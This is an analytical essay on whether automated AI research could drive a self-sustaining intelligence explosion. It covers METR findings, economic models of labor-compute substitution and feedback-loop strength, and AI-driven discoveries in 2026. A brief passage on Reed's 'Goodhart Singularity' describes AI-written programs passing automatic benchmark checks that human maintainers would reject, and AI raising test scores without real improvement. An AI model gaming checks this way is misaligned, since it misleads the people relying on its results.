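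Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, graded the answers. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, provided that Claude graded the answers fairly.

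A fairer comparison would give models and human experts the same open-ended research tasks. Each participant would choose the experiments and interpret the results, and the same coding agent would run the experiments for everyone. This would separate research judgment from programming skill, and the computing power each participant used would show how well they had chosen their experiments.

Judgment of this kind may matter more for an intelligence explosion than faster coding does, because it can reduce the number of experiments that research needs. If a machine learns as much from one experiment as people learn from two, the same computers support twice as much research. Someone who still believed Chollet's 2017 argument could object that experiments will limit AI research however fast a machine thinks or writes programs, but better judgment can ease that limit. The machine would still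 have to know which problems are worth studying.

Judgment about which research is worth doing is hard to test, because experts often disagree. Anthropic asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety experiments and turned their preferences into a benchmark of 92 pairs. It estimated that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest level of effort. With 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 45% and 55%, and occasionally reach 60%. So the model showed little sign of good judgment about which research to do, though it was very good at carrying research out.

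### What AI still can't do alone

AI development clearly feeds back on itself, since Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic uses to develop later versions of Claude. Chollet never denied that this could happen. There is fairly good evidence that such feedback has sped up progress at Anthropic, but none that it has done so at Google DeepMind.

It is harder to tell whether the feedback is accelerating. METR compared a single year with the period before it, which can't distinguish a one-time jump from a steady climb. If the old rate of progress was 1, a rate that jumped to 2 and stayed there would produce the same total over the year as one that climbed steadily from 1 to 3, but only the climbing rate would be likely to keep rising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the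 next year. That finding is worth taking seriously, but the details are among the evidence Anthropic removed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will automate this research from whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power, and considers the second question much less settled.

No company has reported an AI that runs the whole process without people, as a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense would. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers had described early signs that this might change soon. People still choose the main goals, decide which results to trust and, at DeepMind, take part in most code changes.

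Chollet wrote that an AI could no more build its successor than any one of us could. That is therefore still correct if he meant a single AI working alone. But companies don't use AI that way. Anthropic runs many copies of Claude alongside its staff, and together they seem to be improving its models much faster than the staff did with weaker AI. Chollet's comparison with one isolated person was a poor guide to how much AI could contribute when used like this.

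## 2025 and 2026: could the feedback sustain itself?

METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but an intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI capability to bring the next one sooner, even if nobody hires more researchers or buys more chips. Chollet argued in 2017 that bottlenecks would prevent this, and economists have since put the argument into equations. Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on a few quantities that AI companies could measure but have published little about.

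### Faster thinkers with the same computers

Yudkowsky's guess that AI progress might speed up 50-fold, if researchers thought a thousand times faster but kept ordinary computers, had a companion. If the researchers stayed the same and their computers became a thousand times faster, he wrote in MIRI's reply, progress would probably speed up by a factor of 5 at most. Suppose progress is a product of powers of research labor *L* and computing power *E*, as in Cotra's formula. His guesses then give

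$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.57}E^{0.23}$$

because 1,000 to the power 0.57 is about 50, and 1,000 to the power 0.23 is about 5. A 10% increase in labor would speed up progress by about 5.5%, and 10% more computing power would speed it up by about 2.2%.

The guesses don't quite fit this formula, though. If researchers and computers both ran a thousand times faster, the whole laboratory would too, and progress should speed up by the same factor, but the formula gives only 50 × 5 = 250. A better formula would make extra thinking worth more when computers speed up as well, and less when they don't.

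Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless. Two brands of the same flour have a very high one. In AI research, labor stands in for computing power when people think harder about an experiment and so need fewer runs to learn the same thing. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the standard formula is

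$$\text{progress} = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

With *σ* = 0.5, this simplifies to 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*). A thousandfold increase in labor alone then gives 2/(0.001 + 1), which is just under 2. The following table shows how much faster progress becomes at other elasticities when computing power stays fixed:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
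|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Chollet's bottleneck is real whenever the elasticity is below 1, but the limit it sets varies enormously. Yudkowsky's two guesses, together with the assumption that speeding up everything a thousandfold speeds up progress a thousandfold, imply an elasticity of about 0.88 and a greater weight on labor. Faster thinking alone could then speed up progress about 4,000-fold before it hit the limit, which would do little to support Chollet's argument. Past experience is a poor guide because a tenfold increase in labor has fairly similar effects in all four rows of the table, and the big differences appear only after much larger changes than any laboratory has seen.

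People can be a bottleneck too, if AI can do only some of the work. According to a formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI with unlimited computing power can multiply research capacity by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where *α* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *σ* now measures how well one task can stand in for another. With *σ* = 0.5, the limit is 4 when AI can do half the tasks, 100 when it can do 90%, and 10,000 when it can do 99%. This limit disappears once AI can do everything, so it lasts only as long as there is something that only people can do.

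Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects that to be a couple of years at most, and possibly a couple of months. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research shares the features that made this possible, since a computer can often check the results and an AI can practice thousands of times. This is a good argument about how quickly AI could acquire the skills, but it is less convincing about what happens next, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while finding out whether a training method works on a large model may require training one.

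### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power at AI companies, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only software improves. If the elasticity is above 1, the growing number of AI researchers will set off an explosion as long as their effort outpaces the rising difficulty of the problems. If it is below 1, computing power eventually caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed team of people would make progress at an accelerating rate. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and Bloom and colleagues found that discoveries became harder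 to make in nearly every industry they studied.

Their method relies on prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of computing, a company trying to keep its costs down should use about 20% more computing power per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only about 5% more if it is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' use of it per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the range in which computing would become a bottleneck.

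But AI models also grew, and experiments may have to be nearly as large as the largest models to be informative about them. Whitfill and Wu ran a second analysis in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best models. Each such experiment became more expensive over time, even though computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

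The data can't show which analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed it was one third of the computing power used in training, at every company and in every year. They based this on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore the same throughout their data, so the second estimate can't come from watching companies choose to run more or fewer of them. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

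A later estimate is that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may count different things, and a wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But estimates this far apart for one company in one year make it hard to be very confident that the ratio was stable for a decade.

An experiment would be far better than this. A company could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and measure how much faster they progressed. That would be expensive, so a cheaper version might vary the amount of AI labor each team gets. Managers could also estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,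 2026) proposes all three. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, describes the 2025 results as inconclusive.

### How strong is the loop?

Even if computing power eventually caps research effort, AI progress could accelerate for a long time first, depending on how strong the feedback is before it reaches the cap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that skeptics often focus on how long it takes to develop better chips, although AI might become much more capable through software alone. Forethought thinks software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, AI that did all the research might overcome diminishing returns.

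Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop in more detail in a paper first released in July 2026 and revised in September. In a note that METR published in July, Cunningham and Whitfill say they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it to mean such different things. The paper instead examines *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI is enough to make progress speed up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

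The loop has three links. Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1$$

Here *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, and *g*<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research effort. *ε*<sub>C,A</sub> measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and *ε*<sub>R,C</sub> measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

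Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year, so the first ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index rise with training computing power at a rate that suggests tripling algorithmic efficiency should add about 7 points, which corresponds to *ε*<sub>C,A</sub> = 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive. Seven such gains nearly triple research effort, so better AI would supply the growth that companies now get by hiring people and buying chips.

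They calculated the current value by spreading the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This comes to 9% per point, or about 60% of the required strength. The fourfold estimate was probably too high, and it concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also measured people's output, while computing power accounts for much of the research effort in their model.

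The other inputs are uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5 to 10 times a year, some of which cover only the first stage of training. Putting each into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives very different answers:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
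|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.2 |

Under the highest estimate, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. That isn't good evidence that it is, because another estimate in the same table makes the loop only a fifth as strong as it needs to be. But the highest estimate does show that the headline comparison of 9% with 15% could easily be reversed.

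An average over more than a year also hides any recent change. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026 and about a twelvefold one in October. If both figures accurately measured research effort, that effort would have tripled in seven months, and the loop would have passed the threshold if the company's best model had gained fewer than about 7 points in that time. The October polls were too informal to establish this, but Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect the gain per point to be rising.

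In METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and intend it as a first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, find none of the evidence overwhelming, and say that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Chollet made a much stronger claim, that such systems can't achieve even exponential progress in practice.

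### How an acceleration could stall

A feedback loop that is strong enough to sustain itself today may weaken later, as Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks implies. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts of training that AI can't improve make up most of the cost. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

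Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Some evidence suggests that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. With *T* = 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case, a company whose AI discovered much better algorithms would have to wait for new chips to benefit from them. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they expected models to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

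Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a less mathematical case for friction, arguing that loss and repetition increase as a company puts more agents and computing power into a problem. Chollet made a similar point about communication between researchers. In the equations, this means research effort grows more slowly than the number of agents. If a hundred times as many agents got only ten times as much done, the loop would be weaker, but it could still accelerate if the other links were strong enough.

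More capable AI, however, also brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration because it is slower, but include it in a fuller model, where it adds to the feedback and could relieve a shortage of computing power. So a bottleneck that stops software from improving by itself doesn't necessarily stop the industry from improving AI.

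The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to check. That would satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms without producing the machines Good imagined, which would far exceed people in general ability.

Finally, each trip around the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Suppose every round takes a month, and AI becomes 2 times as capable in the first month, 4 times in the second, 8 times in the third, with the multiplier doubling each month. After six months it is about 2 million times as capable. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite, so it doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues'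 definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires infinite capability in finite time. Chollet and Yudkowsky would surely both have called a 2-million-fold gain in six months an explosion, so the distinction hardly matters for their argument.

### Naam's case for a weaker loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam was much more skeptical in September 2026. In Noahpinion's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he used Cunningham and colleagues' model to estimate that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

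In their formula, this large gap comes from a modest difference in one number, the percentage that each point on the index adds to research effort. If the other inputs stay the same, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak means that each point adds 1.5% to 3%, instead of 9%. Over 16 points, that multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.6, instead of 4. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the loop much closer to Naam's estimate than to the one based on Anthropic's staff.

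Researchers can also estimate this number without asking people how productive they feel. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running the existing one for longer suggests that an extra point of capability is worth 15% to 30% more AI labor. How much this adds to total research effort depends on how important AI labor is, and its share of research spending is a fair guide to that if companies spend sensibly. With a share of 10%, each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, the range that Naam's conclusion requires. By this estimate, AI labor would have to account for at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold.

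No company has published that share, and it may be changing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so a low estimate could have been right at the start of the year and badly out of date by the summer. The method also assumes that companies have already adjusted their spending to what AI can do, which seems unlikely when AI is improving this fast.

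Naam's other arguments concern how to measure progress. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of acceleration. Whether a trend seems to accelerate depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as with Elo ratings and life expectancy.

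The choice of scale doesn't affect the strength of the loop, as long as both links involving capability use the same scale. If Epoch AI split every point into two, a given improvement in algorithms would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much to research effort, so the product would stay the same. Redrawing Naam's graphs on a different scale therefore can't by itself refute or support his estimate.

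It does matter whether the measure reflects real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that AI should be able to finish 80% of the time, based on benchmarks, with the length OpenAI and Google have found in their own work. The benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If that ratio stayed constant, it would only mean a delay, of about 20 months if task lengths doubled every four months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. If that continues, benchmark gains will bring less and less extra research effort, and the feedback loop will be weaker than index scores suggest. Four months is a short time, though, and people may give AI messier tasks as it improves, which would hide some of its progress.

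His claim that there is no sign of acceleration has aged less well, at least for Anthropic. He made it before METR's assessment came out. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the doubling at Anthropic, research effort there must have risen by more than 1.3-fold, the bottom of his range. Google DeepMind's steady trend still fits his view. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith summarizes, take a middle position. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

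Naam therefore disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues mostly about how much research effort a more capable model adds. A company could test this by randomly assigning each research team its newest model or the previous one and comparing how much the teams improved the company's algorithms.

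## 2026: discovery, real-world limits and the role of civilization

Chollet meant his environment claim to apply to every kind of problem, so it can be tested outside AI companies too. His main evidence was that people with very high IQs don't "solve major outstanding problems", as MIRI quotes him. For a while, AI didn't either. In April 2025 Patel asked why language models that had memorized nearly every known fact hadn't made any new discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 survey of public discoveries, includes his question, but by then AI had made some.

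### Where discovery has sped up

METR had AI agents collect records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithm design, then audited the results, though it warned that mistakes probably remain. It looked for changes in the slope of the trends around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might start to show. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, to include those where people used AI without mentioning it. This method can't rule out other causes for a change in slope.

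The clearest change was in security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a program or crash it, and people were reporting far more of them:

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 18 |
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 15 |
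| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

The last column is probably too low for Microsoft, which wrote in July that AI was helping defenders find more flaws. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck found that reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap may close.

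Mathematics was harder to judge. Between January and July, the number of combinatorics papers posted each month on the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 to 743, but a count of papers is a poor measure of their importance. METR therefore checked several well-known lists of open problems, and found that AI had helped to settle three of the problems in 2026. The best known is the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with Claude. The other two were on a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, of which people had been solving just under two a year. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

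It found no clear acceleration in the seven series on algorithm optimization. These cover two competitions to train small neural networks quickly, a prize for compressing text, two measures of progress on a class of planning problems, the chess program Stockfish, and the best proven limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 and was still doing so. Its developers credited a language model in only one change to its main code, which made the program 0.6% faster.

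This is a problem for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, because making programs more efficient is much of what an AI would have to do to improve itself. In one of the competitions, nanoGPT, entrants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and AI's five credited contributions account for only a small part of that. But the overall drop averages about 2.5-fold a year, so AI would have to contribute a great deal to make the curve visibly steeper. Some of the other series could hardly have shown an effect yet, because one had no data from 2026, and the records for text compression and matrix multiplication change so rarely that a few months without a new one mean little.

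METR itself found the result puzzling, since researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI system improved the best known solution to all five optimization problems they tried. It suggests that people may have spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be worse at optimization than at finding vulnerabilities, or that the data may be worse in some fields. It also suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic deliberately limits how much one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, will help with developing frontier language models.

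Secrecy could plausibly explain the training competitions, especially since METR later found that progress inside Anthropic had sped up. It doesn't explain Stockfish well, because an AI company would have little reason to hide a better chess program. How easily a computer can check the answer can't explain the difference either, because every series has a score or a provable bound. So AI that can do impressive work on a well-defined problem doesn't automatically speed up the whole field, at least not within a few months.

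### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger soon after the survey. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite speeds. The proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) gives their number as about 10,000. Together that is about 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

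On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these research problems.

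Then, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* > 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that all of its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for counting them would be off by no more than about 1.1 million.

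The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that doesn't need the outside force.

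These results are strong evidence against the environment claim in mathematics. Number theorists had the same libraries, journals and computers as Claude, and many badly wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If their surroundings had been the limit, adding a different kind of mind to the same surroundings shouldn't have helped. The results also show that a system trained on human writing can go beyond what people have written in mathematics, which was unclear from the early language models.

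Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, though, because mathematicians need very little from the physical world and so spend less time waiting than most scientists do. A proof in 88 hours doesn't imply that AI could cure a disease as quickly.

### What the proofs drew on

Chollet could reply, with considerable evidence, that these were civilization's results more than Claude's or OpenAI's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes press coverage in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge, an expert in the field, had also spent months guiding Claude.

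Several disputes about credit illustrate the same point. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes dispute is more bitter. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

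Whoever is right about Navier–Stokes, these results depended on earlier mathematics. A Claude trained only on the mathematics of 1859 would presumably not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. So the results support the part of the civilization claim that concerns where knowledge comes from, but not Chollet's conclusion that a better mind would therefore add little. Everyone else had access to those 50 years of number theory too, and the proof still didn't appear until an AI worked on it, as we would expect if capability is closer to the product of a mind and its surroundings than to the smaller of the two.

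People also chose the problems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find whole new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, and they value a hard conjecture partly for the theories people invent while trying to prove it. An AI company mostly wants to know which method trains a better model, and can use it without knowing why it works.

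This difference matters because understanding has already become a bottleneck in mathematics. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Rubinstein has used AI to write a 265-page guide, but its main argument depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

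A computer can certify a theorem in a day, and other AIs can then use it immediately, without waiting for people to understand it. If they did have to wait, human reading speed would limit progress, much as Chollet thought other parts of a system would. Human understanding still limits how much people learn from AI mathematics.

### Backlogs outside mathematics

In other fields, AI's work feeds into a slower process. After someone finds a software flaw, the program's maintainers still have to confirm it, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some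 of the others may be recent or unimportant, and maintainers may have fixed some without updating the list. Even so, AI is evidently finding flaws faster than people can deal with them.

Scientists report something similar in *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the US and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

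These are scientists' own estimates, and METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be. If the seven-hour figure is right, a scientist with a 40-hour week could do about 1.2 times as much as before, but only if every part of the work could expand equally. The backlog suggests that it can't, because a laboratory with twice as many ideas but the same number of microscopes would mostly accumulate untested ideas.

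Chollet's claim about the environment holds up fairly well here, because surroundings are limiting the pace of discovery. But the bottleneck can only have *moved* to testing if it was at least partly somewhere else before. If scientists had always had more good hypotheses than they could test, better tools for producing hypotheses would only have made the list longer. So their own time and thinking must have been part of what held them back. AI can also help with the growing backlog by picking out the hypotheses most worth testing.

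Published science shows little overall acceleration. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analyzed 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all. Papers contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before. Brand also had AI models review 4,800 proofs. If anything, proofs from 2025 had more mistakes than those from earlier years, including simple algebra errors, although Brand had expected fewer because authors can now ask a chatbot to check their work.

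Brand's results date from June 2026 and much of the data ends in 2025, so they don't cover the autumn's proofs. The mistakes in proofs are still informative, because checking a proof with AI requires no laboratory. Brand suspects that many researchers weren't using AI this way yet. Other likely causes of the delay are people's limited attention, the time experiments take, and the expense of running the best models. Habits and prices can change within a few years, but waiting for an experiment is harder to avoid. We can't yet tell from the evidence how much of the delay will last.

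### Does AI have to learn from the world?

If the world sets the pace of science, it might also set the pace at which AI becomes more capable. Tom Reed makes this case in Reed (2026), *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed accepts that AI may soon do all the work of AI research. But he doesn't expect this to lead quickly to machines that surpass people at everything, for reasons that go roughly like this:

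1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practicing them.
2. AI companies have plenty of text *about* most tasks but very few records of people doing them. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work.
3. More efficient learning doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply it either. An AI can't judge whether it is getting better at a task if it never sees the real results, and it can't simulate what customers or voters want before they have made their choices.
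5. So AI has to go out and do these jobs in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI improving itself in a closed data center would keep raising its test scores without getting much better at anything else. He notes that human maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the AI-written programs that passed the automatic checks of one popular coding benchmark.

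This argument improves on Chollet's. It doesn't need the no free lunch theorem or the octopus example, and it explains why AI is so good at some things and so bad at others. It also predicts that AI will progress fastest where it can practice, and the proofs of autumn 2026 fit that prediction well.

The first step looks weaker than it did when Reed published the essay on May 7, because GPT-6 Astra has since completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the provider adapter. The step is also open to Yudkowsky's old objection that showing a mind needs *some* experience doesn't show that it needs a lot. But a new drug or business plan doesn't provide the immediate feedback that a game gives after every move.

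Much depends on whether AI can gain the experience in parallel. If a million copies each work for a day and pool what they learn, they collect more than 2,700 years of experience in 24 hours. The need for deployment would then slow progress much less than it seems to. But a million copies can't find out today what a drug does to patients after five years. Reed's claim is therefore much stronger for tasks with slow results than for the many jobs where results arrive within hours or days.

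Patel used to hold a view close to Reed's. In June 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website about a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AIs would do different jobs across the economy and learn from them. In Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected learning on the job to be the main source of further gains once AI could do what people do. Copies would bring back what they had learned and merge it. He didn't expect one company to pull far ahead, since rivals would copy the method. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot but the millionth would see little that the others had missed.

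Patel thus saw deployment as a cause of an intelligence explosion, while Reed thinks it would slow one down. The two views are compatible, because an AI that must work in the world to improve will improve more slowly at first, but each improvement will get it more work and therefore more experience.

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind about how necessary deployment is. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that progress in AI research alone would make AI better at nearly everything. GPT-6 is still narrow, because it can help solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. Even so, it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on translation, and researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, but both turned out to be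 useful far more widely.

He also disputes the idea that better data must come from outside. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the initial training of language models than better designs did. But the data improved mostly through better filtering and artificially generated text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field.

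This is a serious but incomplete answer to Reed's second step. Better filtering can get more out of existing text, but Reed's complaint is that for many tasks there is nothing to filter. Patel's list of ways to measure general progress has the same gap. It includes predicting unseen text, mastering a new video game and solving open mathematical problems, and an AI could do all three without ever dealing with a customer. The AI researcher Cindy Wu raised a similar objection, that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't exploit. Patel's examples do show that methods developed on narrow tests have often carried over to other work, but they don't show how far this will go.

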